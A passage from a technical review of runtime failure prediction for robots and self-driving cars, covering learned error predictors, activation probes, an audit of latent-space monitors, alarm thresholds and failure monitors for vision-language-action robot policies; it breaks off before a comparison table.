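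Rabiee and Biswas argued for this kind of training in 2023 because small errors are common and have causes similar to those of rare disasters. In many frames, for example, a few features fall on the robot's moving shadow and have large errors, but enough good features remain to keep the position estimate correct. The network learns from these frames that shadows are unreliable, so when a shadow later fills most of the view, it can give those features little weight and prevent a failure. This partly addresses the concern that there are too few failures to train on. It works only if the cause of the disaster also appears in mild form, so it would not help with a sudden loss of the image.

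The software uses the predicted errors twice. It takes more features from parts of the image with low predicted error, and it limits the influence of doubtful features when it calculates the camera's path. That calculation looks for the path and map that minimise the sum of a penalty *L* over all features. If *e* is the size of a feature's error, then

*L*(*e*) = *e*² for *e* ≤ δ, and *L*(*e*) = 2δ*e* − δ² for *e* > δ.

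Beyond the limit δ the penalty grows only in a straight line, so a single feature cannot pull the solution with a force greater than 2δ. Ordinary software uses the same δ for every feature. Here it depends on the prediction:

δ = δ_max (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*).

A feature with *c* = 0 keeps the full limit. The limit falls to a third of that at *c* = 0.5 and to about a twentieth at 0.9, and at *c* = 1 the feature has no influence.

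Rabiee and Biswas added the method to ORB-SLAM, a widely used program that already has several filters for bad matches. They tested it on two public benchmarks, KITTI and EuRoC, and on data they collected to include reflections, glare and shadows.

| Test | ORB-SLAM | With predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between tracking failures, real robot | 357 m | 621 m |
| Distance between tracking failures, simulated car | 313 m | 450 m |
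| Position error, real robot | 9.20% | 5.85% |
| Position error, simulated car | 18.20% | 12.25% |
| Position error, EuRoC | 5.64% | 4.74% |
| Position error, KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% |

ORB-SLAM never loses track on KITTI, so the new version had little to improve there. On EuRoC, about 70 per cent of the average improvement comes from one of the eleven recordings, and the new version did slightly worse on four. The large gains appear on the researchers' own difficult data, where the training and test runs were separate but covered the same conditions. The real robot, for example, drove about seven kilometres around one campus in a single week.

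The new version, which drops doubtful features, lost track more often than the original in two of the simulated drives. Rabiee and Biswas attribute this to fast turns, when few features match from one frame to the next. The network rejected the features on the road surface and the software could not find replacements, whereas the original kept going with bad features and a large error. Whether losing track is worse than a large error depends on whether the robot can stop when it loses track.

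### A learned controller in a new environment

The 2023 article by Rabiee and Biswas generalises the two projects. It treats any perception program's output as the true state plus an error whose distribution depends on the input. A robot can collect samples of this error without human help by comparing the program's estimate with one from a better source, such as another sensor or a slow, accurate program run after the drive. It can also use a later estimate of the state at that same moment, which is usually better because more data have arrived. The failure predictor then learns to predict the error distribution from the raw input.

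The two earlier projects dealt with hand-designed software. Rabiee and Biswas also used simulated driving to test a predictor for GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from two cameras. They counted an estimate as a failure if it was off by more than a metre. They compared the predictor with two methods that rely on the depth network itself. The ensemble method trains three copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their answers differ. The dropout method runs one copy three times with random parts switched off. All three methods used training data from a simulated city, and the researchers tested them on new drives through that city and in a simulated neighbourhood that had supplied no training data.

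| Method | Recall, same city | Recall, new neighbourhood | F1, same city | F1, new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned failure predictor | 0.870 | 0.816 | 0.687 | 0.652 |
| Ensemble | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Dropout | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.626 | 0.672 |

Recall normally means the share of failures caught, and F1 combines it with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. These figures seem to be averages over failures and non-failures, because an untuned version of the dropout method predicted almost no failures and still had a recall of 0.50. A predictor with a recall of 0.5 is therefore no better than one that never predicts a failure, and 0.816 doesn't mean that the predictor caught 82 per cent of the failures.

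The failure predictor had the best recall in the familiar city but lost that lead in the new neighbourhood, and its F1 score fell while the ensemble's stayed the same. It kept an advantage on a third measure, which rewards accurate probabilities and is close to what it was trained to optimise. Rabiee and Biswas conclude that it works well on unfamiliar data too. That is fair, since it kept most of its ability, but it lost more recall and F1 than the other two methods. The test also covered only one new environment, from the same simulator. Averaging three failure predictors raised recall to 0.831 but lowered F1 to 0.640, so it didn't help much.

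The predictor's clearest advantage was its speed and low memory use. It needed 17 milliseconds per image and 17 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for either of the other methods. On a small robot, that difference could affect whether a warning arrives in time.

### Records of past visits to a place

Some errors recur in the same place, so a car that drives one route repeatedly can record where its perception has failed and use that record to predict errors, even without the current image. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, drove a route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres and collecting 70,000 images. The controllers were two programs that detect pedestrians in camera images, and a laser-based detector supplied the labels.

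At each location, the method counts *k* correct detections out of *n* events. The other events are missed pedestrians and false detections. The method starts by assuming that all values of the detector's success rate there, θ, are equally likely. The standard update from these counts gives a beta distribution for θ with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. The probability that the detector is failing at this location is the probability that θ is below a chosen threshold τ. The car hands control to the driver if the expected loss from driving on is greater than the expected loss from a needless handover.

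Suppose the detector was right in three of four events and τ is 0.6. The distribution gives a probability of 0.34 that θ is below 0.6. If driving with a failing detector and handing over needlessly are equally bad, the car keeps control, because 0.34 is less than 0.66. If driving with a failing detector is three times as bad, the expected losses are 1.01 for keeping control and 0.66 for handing over, so the car hands over. On a street with no record, the distribution is flat, and the probability that θ is below τ equals τ. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the car hands over there when τ is above 0.5 and drives on when it is below, so the decision depends entirely on a setting that the engineers chose in advance.

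Gurău and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which past events to count. The first counts every event recorded nearby and can make its predictions before the journey begins. The second counts only events from images that match the current view well enough to locate the car, so a night drive relies mainly on earlier night drives. Because the second method needs the current image, it gives less notice.

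At τ = 0.6 with equal costs, the location-only method offered to drive on 6.6 per cent of frames with the older detector, and the method that also uses appearance did so on 41.3 per cent. The detector made an error while the car was offering to drive on 1.4 and 12.4 per cent of all frames, respectively. (The figures add up only if these are shares of all frames.) It therefore erred on about 21 per cent of the frames that the location-only method accepted and 30 per cent of those that the appearance method accepted, compared with 43 per cent over the whole route. The records do identify better stretches of road, but the detector still makes many errors on them. At equal shares of automated driving, the appearance method made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

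The predictions were also too unstable for a human driver. With the newer detector and one choice of settings, the car's decision changed about every metre on average. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that drivers can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady the vehicle. They leave smoothing the decisions to later work.

Their labels can make a better controller appear worse. The newer detector seemed to make errors on more frames than the older one, but the researchers suspect that it was finding pedestrians the laser had missed. If so, a failure predictor trained on these labels would learn to raise alarms where the camera was right.

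### What the input leaves out

The same training method works for many kinds of controller, from hand-built geometry to neural networks, but each trained predictor is specific to one controller. Rabiee and Biswas note that engineers must retrain the predictor when they change the perception program. They consider it reasonable to assume that small updates leave the pattern of errors mostly unchanged, so brief further training is enough, but they don't test this.

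A controller without memory or randomness gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so the image determines whether it errs. To predict every error from the image, a predictor would have to imitate the controller, including its peculiar mistakes, and would lose its advantage in size and speed. Small predictors succeed because many errors have visible causes, such as glare, blur or wet floors, that cause problems for most vision software.

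Errors that come from gaps in a controller's own training are harder to spot in the image. In the Milton Keynes recordings, a detector always mistook a bicycle rack for a pedestrian, although the rack was clear and well lit and nothing in the image suggested difficulty. A record of the place catches this error after a few visits, but a predictor that judges images needs examples of similar racks. Rabiee and Biswas raise a related concern, that a learned predictor may fail on the same images as a learned controller. They reply that the predictor has an easier task, since recognising that an image is too dark to judge depth is simpler than judging the depth. This argument applies to images that contain too little information, but not to a clear image that the controller misreads because its training included nothing similar.

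Some causes of failure aren't in the current image. SLAM software depends on its map and on the features it has matched so far, but the IV-SLAM network receives only still images, which may be why it has trouble with fast turns. The drone's predictor gets some of this history from optical flow. Daftry and colleagues expected that adding the controller's confidence would improve the predictor further, on systems with enough time to compute it. They did not test this, but Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that the sum of the two scores beat either alone supports their expectation, as does the ensemble's steadier result in the new neighbourhood.

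## Predicting errors from outputs, vehicle state and internal activations

A failure predictor can use the vehicle's physical state, the controller's outputs, or the controller's internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. These sources can provide information that a single camera image does not show, such as whether the car is braking hard or its planner has proposed three different paths within a second. Anyone who can log a vehicle's data can use its state and outputs, but using activations requires access to the network.

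### Vehicle state and planned trajectories

In 2020, Kuhn and colleagues treated BMW's driving software as a black box, giving their predictor only the car's state and the number of objects it had detected. They reported an accuracy above 80 per cent up to seven seconds before a disengagement. Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), gives a fuller account based on six months of test drives around Munich. It uses the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second stretches of undisturbed driving, over 14 hours in all.

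The state consists of five numbers, recorded ten times a second: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and angular speed. The predictor receives the last three seconds of data, or 150 numbers. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information from one step to the next. It outputs a failure probability, which Kuhn averages over the last 30 predictions so that a bump in the road does not set off an alarm.

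On test data with equal numbers of failures and successes, this version was right 78.2 per cent of the time. It caught more than 75 per cent of failures seven seconds before the disengagement. This was the longest warning the experiment could measure, because the recordings covered ten seconds and the predictor needed three of them before its first output.

Kuhn also found that the car drove faster on average in the undisturbed stretches, and almost twice as fast in those the predictor got right as in those it wrongly flagged. The predictor missed disengagements more often at higher speeds. Kuhn concludes that it had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. This is useful if slow traffic is harder for the software, but it means that part of the accuracy may come from telling city junctions from open roads. Testing the predictor on undisturbed driving at matched speeds would show how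 much. The predictor also used cues other than speed, since removing any one of the five numbers lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

The state records what the car has already done, while a planned trajectory also contains what it is about to do. A car approaching an obstacle that its software handles badly may still be driving straight while its plan swings left, then right, then back again. In work that Kuhn published with Hofbauer in 2021, the predictor searches successive plans for such patterns. The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second, each consisting of 30 points covering the next three seconds. Kuhn rotated the plans to a common direction so that the predictor could not learn, for example, that failures happen when driving north.

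The plans changed before disengagements. A measure of how sharply they bend stayed at about 25 degrees in undisturbed driving but exceeded 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a failure. Plans were also a little shorter in the failure sequences, averaging 30.9 metres compared with 34.2. A simple classifier given only the bend and length of a single plan reached an AUROC of 0.72. An LSTM reached 0.78 from sequences of those two measures and 0.87 from sequences of the plans' points.

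Kuhn compared these predictors with one based on camera images and with the average of all three scores. The test data again contained equal numbers of failures and successes.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| All three, averaged | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

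The trajectory predictor was better than the state predictor when the disengagement was more than three seconds away, and slightly worse within three seconds. This fits the idea that trouble appears in the plan before it appears in the car's motion. The state predictor's late advantage is harder to interpret, because some of its late successes may come from detecting the driver's own braking or steering before the logged takeover.

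The combined predictor caught over 86 per cent of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15 per cent. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) had reported about the same accuracy from state and images, but with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Even 15 per cent is high for ordinary driving, because nearly every moment is undisturbed and about one in seven would raise an alarm. But the state predictor is small, with about 20,000 parameters, and a carmaker can train one without knowing how the driving software works inside.

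### Probes on object detectors

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network, whose parameters no longer change. Engineers run the network on labelled examples, store the activations from one or more layers, and train the probe to predict the failure label from them. The probe adds little computation because the network already computes these activations. As with image-based predictors, engineers must usually retrain the probe when the network changes, in this case because the same activation may then represent something different.

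Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, built a probe for software that detects cars and people in driving images. They scored each image by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or places its boxes badly. An image counted as a failure if its mAP was below a threshold λ, which they set so that a chosen percentage of the labelled images fell below it. Failure was therefore relative to the detector's usual performance.

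The detector's last convolutional layer produces many activation maps, each a grid of numbers covering the image. For each map, Rahman and colleagues computed the mean, maximum and standard deviation, so a layer with 2,048 maps gives the probe 6,144 numbers. These numbers show how strongly each feature is present but not where in the image it occurs.

Let *y* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let *p* be the probe's estimated probability of failure. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, here with a weight *w* on failures, averaged over the examples:

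*L* = −*w* *y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

With *w* = 1, a failure that the probe scores at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it scores at 0.2 adds 1.61. Rahman and colleagues kept *w* at 1 and compensated for the shortage of failures by sampling equal numbers of successes and failures. An alternative is to set *w* to the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With 80 successes and 20 failures, *w* is 4, and the failure scored at 0.2 adds 6.44. Both methods inflate the scores, as rebalancing generally does.

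Rahman and colleagues used two sets of driving images, KITTI and the more varied BDD. They trained the detector on 60 per cent of a set, used another 20 per cent to label its errors and train the probe, and tested the probe on the rest. They also tested the detector and probe together on the other data set, a case of dataset shift, where the data in use come from a different source than the training data. The table gives AUROCs for the larger of their two detectors, including those of two simple scores that need only its outputs.

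| Trained on | Tested on | Activation probe | Mean confidence | Number of confident detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.846 | 0.358 | 0.110 |
| BDD | BDD | 0.795 | 0.665 | 0.363 |
| BDD | KITTI | 0.587 | 0.566 | 0.447 |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.825 | 0.710 | 0.497 |

The probe has the highest AUROC in every row, but the detection count's 0.110 on KITTI is misleading. Rahman and colleagues treated a high count as a warning because they assumed that crowded images would be harder. On KITTI, the failures nearly always had fewer confident detections than the successes, so reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.890, which is better than the probe's 0.846. The researchers could have chosen the direction from their training data. On BDD the reversed count reaches only 0.637, so the probe does outperform simple scores like these on that dataset.

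Activations from this detector may also carry less specific information than they seem to. When Rahman and colleagues instead used features from an unrelated scene-recognition network, the AUROC on KITTI was 0.823. Much of the probe's success on KITTI could come from recognising difficult scenes, which a predictor that receives only the image can also do.

Under dataset shift, the probe still worked when the system moved from KITTI to BDD but was only a little better than guessing when it moved from BDD to KITTI. Rahman and colleagues point out that it caught 81.4 per cent of failures in the second case. But if the ROC curve has its usual bowed shape, catching that many with an AUROC of 0.587 implies false alarms on at least 64 per cent of the images without failures, which makes the probe of little help.

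The score for a single image can also change sharply from one frame to the next, so judging each frame separately can cause false alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) therefore predicts mAP over a sliding window of images.

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a detector's final layer rather than on hand-chosen statistics of them. They extended this kind of monitoring to dataset shift, where Rahman and colleagues had uneven results. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) re-ran a version of the method on KITTI and BDD100K, without testing transfer between the two, and compared it with a classifier that used only the detector's confidence scores. They counted an image as a failure if the detector missed any object, because mAP averages over classes and can hide a single missed pedestrian.

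On KITTI, the final-layer activations gave AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.793 for two detectors, compared with 0.854 and 0.735 for the confidence scores. On BDD100K, the confidence scores were slightly ahead for both, at 0.798 against 0.774 and 0.701 against 0.697. Keser and Knoll's own method combines activations from four layers, with a learned weight for each. It had the highest AUROC in all four cases, although its lead over the confidence scores on BDD100K was less than 0.02. However, for one detector on KITTI, it missed 21 per cent of the failures at the chosen threshold, while the final-layer method missed 6 per cent.

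Keser and Knoll compared probes on activations with classifiers on outputs, but did not test whether combining the two works better than using outputs alone. That comparison would help in deciding whether to read a controller's internal activations. It also matters for robot policies, because SAFE, a failure detector for such policies, relies on activations.

### The 2026 audit of activation-based monitors

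In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a September preprint, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared three classifiers on each of two driving networks. One was a probe trained on activations, one was a similar classifier trained on information available without them, and one was trained on both. They fitted the classifiers and chose the thresholds using only training data, and kept frames from the same recording together when splitting the data.

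The first network, LaneSegNet, maps the lanes around a car from seven cameras. Advani and colleagues paired each predicted lane with a real one and measured the Chamfer distance between them, which is the average distance from points on each line to the nearest point on the other. They counted a frame as a failure if this distance averaged more than 0.5 metres over its paired lanes. A probe on LaneSegNet's activations predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.780 on 4,439 test frames.

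The competing classifier reached 0.825 using 167 numbers that describe the map LaneSegNet had drawn, including the confidence, length and curvature of the lanes, the consistency of their width and whether any were near-duplicates. A lane that bends oddly or varies in width is a visible sign of trouble that can be found without access to the network.

The second network, VAD, turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. Advani and colleagues first defined failure as an average distance of more than two metres between VAD's path and the one the human driver took. A probe on 512 of VAD's internal activations scored 0.868. The competing classifier scored 0.924 with only 24 numbers as input. Nine described the car's state, three the driving command (such as a turn) and twelve the planned path. Kuhn's black-box predictors used much the same inputs, but over a sequence instead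 of at one moment.

The table gives AUROCs for the separate and combined classifiers under each definition of failure.

| Network and failure | Activations alone | Without activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lane error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: average distance from human path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
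| VAD: direction differs from human's by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| VAD: touches road boundary where human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

None of the combined classifiers did significantly better than the one without activations. For LaneSegNet, adding activations changed the AUROC by −0.0135 (95 per cent interval −0.035 to +0.008, from 2,000 random resamples of the recordings). Across five training runs with different random starting points, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027). Both intervals include zero, so the data do not show whether activations help or hurt, but any AUROC gain from combining the inputs this way is unlikely to be much more than 0.03.

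Advani and colleagues also kept the two LaneSegNet classifiers separate and trained a third model to combine their scores. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, again with an interval that included zero. If the system rejected the 20 per cent of frames with the highest scores, including the activation score lowered the failure rate among the rest only from 32.86 to 32.78 per cent.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

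Let *y* be the failure label, *a* the activations, and *x* the vehicle state and outputs. A probe that predicts failure from the activations shows that the two are related, meaning that *P*(*y* | *a*) differs from *P*(*y*). The activations are needed only if they improve the prediction when the vehicle state and outputs are already known, which requires *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) to differ from *P*(*y* | *x*).

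A probe can predict a planner's failures better than chance just by detecting the situations in which they are common. For example, suppose a planner fails in 30 of 100 turns and in 2 of 100 straight stretches. A probe that recovers only whether the car is turning predicts failures with an AUROC of 0.76, although it cannot tell which turns will fail. The driving command already contains the same information, so probing the network's activations would add nothing.

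VAD's direction errors come close to this case. A classifier using only the driving command scored 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. In sharp turns, where most of them occur, every classifier was near chance. The activation probe's 0.910 and the competing classifier's 0.922 therefore mostly measure how well they recognise turns. Kuhn's state predictor may have a similar weakness, because it relies on low speed.

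The choice of baseline also affects whether activations appear to be the best source. When failure meant either a large distance from the human path or a new collision, a classifier on car state, planned path and command reached 0.900, compared with 0.844 for the probe on VAD's activations. The activations would have looked best if the probe had been compared only with a classifier on car state and command, which reached 0.753, and one on planned path and command, which reached 0.815.

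LaneSegNet computes its lanes from its activations, so a perfect classifier given all the activations could do at least as well as one given the outputs. But the probes received a heavily compressed version. For one set of activations, Advani and colleagues averaged the network's overhead view into four large squares and then reduced the result to 128 numbers, which may lose details that matter for lane shape. They deliberately used small probes and acknowledge that a more elaborate way of combining activations with outputs might still help.

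### Circular definitions of failure

The comparison on VAD may be flawed. The distance from the human path is calculated from VAD's planned path, which the competing classifier receives as input, so the classifier only has to predict where the human went. A high score might therefore be weak evidence about safety. The sideways and directional errors have the same problem.

Advani and colleagues therefore added two failures that depend on the surroundings. In one, the planned path brings the car within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. In the other, the planned path touches the edge of the road where the human driver's path did not. The labels depend on the positions of other road users and the road edges, which the classifier without activations does not receive. If VAD's activations contain useful information about the scene, a classifier that receives them should predict these failures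 better.

Activations alone scored lower than the other classifier on road-edge failures, at 0.780 against 0.818. On failures involving other road users the two were almost equal, at 0.705 and 0.703, and neither predicted them well. The second comparison is weaker than the first because the table of results has no combined classifier for it, and Advani and colleagues argue that separate scores cannot show whether two sources complement each other. Changing the labels also removes only part of the circularity, because both kinds of failure still depend on the planned path. A fast, sharply curving plan is more likely to reach the road edge wherever that edge is.

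The labels also miss some errors. LaneSegNet's error covers only predicted lanes that the researchers could pair with a real one, so a frame in which the network misses a lane completely can count as a success if the other lanes are accurate. An activation probe might be better at finding missed lanes, which are absent from the drawn map, but the audit did not test this.

Advani and colleagues examined only two networks, and their tests on VAD were open-loop, meaning that VAD planned paths for recorded drives but never steered the car. These tests can't show whether a planned path would have led to a crash, whether VAD would have corrected it a moment later, or whether an alarm would have helped. They have released their labels for 61,432 frames, so others can repeat the comparison with larger probes or different inputs.

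The audit also does not cover a change of conditions, which Advani and colleagues list among the things still to test. Novelty scores based on the same activations did worse than the probes, but these tests also used familiar kinds of data. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that the audit's findings could change under new conditions. When they moved their detector from KITTI to BDD, the activation probe still had an AUROC of 0.825. The number of confident detections, which had predicted KITTI's failures well when its ranking was reversed, fell to 0.497, no better than guessing. They tested only one shift in one direction, and their output scores were much cruder than the 167 numbers used for LaneSegNet, so a strong output-based classifier might have held up just as well.

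## Turning a failure score into a timely alarm

A car or robot needs a rule that turns the predictor's score into an alarm. The rule's two main settings are the threshold and how long the score must stay above it. The audit's AUROCs don't measure whether the alarm will come early enough or how many false alarms there will be.

Suppose a predictor scores a robot once a second, the robot drops a cup in the tenth second, and the nine scores before the drop are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the threshold is 0.55 and one high score is enough, the alarm comes in the third second, seven seconds before the drop. But the score falls back at once, and an equally brief spike in a successful run would cause a false alarm. Requiring two high scores in a row would prevent that false alarm but delay the alarm before the drop to the eighth second, leaving two seconds to react. Lowering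 the threshold to 0.45 would gain one second, but a larger number of successful runs would then cross it.

### False alarms when errors are rare

In another invented case, a car's controller errs in 1 of every 10,000 ten-second windows. The predictor catches 90 per cent of the errors and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the windows without one. Over 10,000 windows, or about 28 hours, it raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The driver gets roughly one false alarm every 17 minutes, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

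Let π be the share of windows with an error, *r* the share of errors caught and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

This equals one half when *f* = π*r* / (1 − π). In the example, *f* is then 0.0001 × 0.9 / 0.9999, which is about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm in about 11,000 windows.

| False-alarm rate per window | False alarms for each true one | Average time between false alarms |
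|---|---|---|
| 1% | 111 | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 11 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.009% | 1 | 31 hours |

Catching every error instead of 90 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. When errors are this rare, engineers gain far more by lowering the false-alarm rate. The driver may notice fewer separate interruptions than the table suggests, because false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run lasted three windows, the driver would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, which is still too often for most people to keep taking the alarms seriously.

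### Thresholds from successful runs

Much of the recent work on alarms concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Many of the tests below use the VLAs OpenVLA and π₀. These tests mostly use LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm.

Researchers usually set the threshold for such policies by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. They score *n* held-out successful runs, take the highest score from each, and set the threshold at the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these peaks, where α is the false-alarm rate they accept. The peak of a new successful run under the same conditions will exceed the threshold with probability at most α.

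For example, with 19 successful runs and an α of 15 per cent, the threshold is the 17th-smallest peak. A new run's peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top three places are above the threshold, so the probability of exceeding it is 3/20, or 15 per cent.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. With the target rate set at 15 per cent, a predictor that output random numbers would also satisfy it, while missing about 85 per cent of failures. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. If engineers set a single threshold from 50 successful runs, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between 6 and 24 per cent. The rate applies to a whole run, so a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day could raise about 30 false alarms.

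Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that the guarantee holds only approximately when a robot starts a new task, because the successful runs used to set the threshold came from familiar tasks. Their failure predictor, Hide-and-Seek, uses a threshold that changes during the run. At each step *t*, they calculate the mean score of successful runs, μₜ, and a measure of the scores' spread, σₜ. They set the threshold at μₜ + *h*σₜ and choose *h* so that most successful runs stay below it throughout. This allows for scores that are naturally higher or more variable in the middle of a task.

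They compared this changing threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and with a single conformal threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. A predictor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5. On familiar tasks with π₀, the changing threshold reached 0.885, the fixed one 0.827 and the single conformal one 0.729. With OpenVLA, all three were between 0.85 and 0.86. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer a single conformal threshold because it is simpler to set. The π₀ result suggests that this choice can reduce accuracy for some scores.

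Setting a separate threshold for each moment of a run gives every moment its own chance of a false alarm. With a 5 per cent chance at each of 50 independent moments, 92 per cent of successful runs would raise at least one. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared separate thresholds on OpenVLA with thresholds that took the whole run into account. Counting a missed failure as an alarm at the very end, the average alarm came 15 per cent of the way through a failed run with separate thresholds, compared with 45 per cent with whole-run thresholds. But balanced accuracy was also lower with separate thresholds, at 0.618 compared with 0.744, which means that much of the apparent earliness came from raising alarms more often.

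These three monitors all raise the alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. Park and colleagues smooth the policy's activations before computing a score, averaging them over four steps for OpenVLA and eight for π₀. Kuhn instead averaged the last 30 scores of his predictor for cars. If a score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there, this average takes 15 predictions to reach 0.5, or 1.5 seconds at ten predictions a second.

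### Learning when trouble begins

Hecker and colleagues could build two seconds of warning into their labels because they knew when the driving model had erred. A robot run is usually labeled only as a success or failure, which doesn't distinguish a good grasp from the bad placement that followed it.

Huang and colleagues label every step of a failed run as a failure. Liu and colleagues use a label that rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last in failed runs and stays at 0 in successful ones. Park and colleagues compare whole runs during training without labeling individual steps, so the network has to learn which steps distinguish the failures.

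The main part of their method compares the highest score in a failed run, *p*_f, with the highest score in a successful run, *p*_s. The penalty for the pair is

max(0, *m* − *p*_f + *p*_s),

where *m* is a margin, set to 1 in their simulation tests. Suppose the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. The penalty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the failed run's peak and lowering the successful run's. Raising the score for an ordinary grasp does not help much, because successful runs contain similar grasps and their peaks would rise too. The score can rise safely only at steps that look unlike anything in the successful runs.

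Another term improves the alarm's timing. It treats the steepest rise in the failed run's score, here at the fourth step, as the start of the trouble, and penalises the network unless the average score after that point exceeds the average before it by a set margin. In the example, the average is 0.2 before and 0.6 after, a difference of 0.4. With the margin of 0.5 that Park and colleagues chose for π₀, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The steepest rise isn't meaningful early in training, so they leave this term out for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data.

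Comparing peaks accounts for most of the accuracy. Alone, it gave a balanced accuracy of 0.825 for OpenVLA and 0.856 for π₀, averaged over familiar and new tasks. Adding the timing term raised these to 0.843 and 0.888, while the timing term alone gave about 0.6. Training the same kind of network with a failure label on every step lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π₀.

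Other results suggest the crude label is not always so harmful. Huang and colleagues found little difference between labelling every step and using a rising label. But for the part of ReAP that judges current images, labelling every step moved the average alarm from 45 per cent of the way through a failed run to 95 per cent. The difference may arise because that part has no memory of earlier steps, whereas ActProbe builds up evidence over the run.

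### Measured lead times in three monitors

To measure lead time, researchers need to know when each failure began. Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to mark the first frame in recordings of failed runs that showed an irreversible mistake or behaviour clearly beyond recovery. Four researchers then checked 76 runs and agreed with the mark in 90.7 per cent of their ratings. They saw the proposed frame before judging it and could allow small timing differences, so they might have agreed less often if they had marked the frames themselves.

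Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly before these marks on average. For OpenVLA, the lead was 4.2 per cent of the run on familiar tasks and 1.9 per cent on new ones. For π₀, it was 7.8 and 5.2 per cent. The failed LIBERO-10 runs in Liu and colleagues' tests lasted 535 frames, and these leads would be about 10 to 42 frames on a run of that length. One version of SAFE, the activation-based detector, raised its alarms late by 27.2 per cent of a run for OpenVLA on new tasks.

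The averages cover only the failures that the predictor caught, and Park and colleagues report accuracies that combine misses with false alarms. For π₀ they give two accuracies that weight these errors differently, so each error rate can be estimated. If the test runs had the same success rate as the policy's runs overall, 84.2 per cent, Hide-and-Seek missed about 17 or 18 per cent of failures on familiar tasks and raised false alarms in 5 or 6 per cent of successful runs. About three-quarters of its alarms would then be true. If the policy improved until it failed in one run in a hundred, and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, only about 13 per cent of the alarms would be true.

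ReAP aims for earlier alarms by taking into account the actions the policy has planned. A detector compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and computes a risk from it. A second network uses that list and the planned actions to predict what the list will be after the robot has carried out those actions. The detector's final layers then compute a second risk from the predicted list. The system raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own threshold. The prediction covers the next ten actions for π₀ but only the next one for OpenVLA, which plans one action at a time.

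The planned actions matter, since the prediction network's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.764 to 0.665 when Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. But predicting further ahead did not make the alarms earlier. For π₀, the average alarm came 46.4 per cent of the way through a failed run with one-step prediction, 46.1 per cent with ten steps and 47.9 per cent with thirty.

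Liu and colleagues measured lead times in much the same way as Park and colleagues, using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to mark when trouble began. They also report how many failures each monitor caught, so its false-alarm rate can be calculated from its balanced accuracy. The table compares ReAP with two versions of SAFE, FIPER (the method from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*), and Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty as it generates actions. A negative lead time means the alarm came after trouble began.

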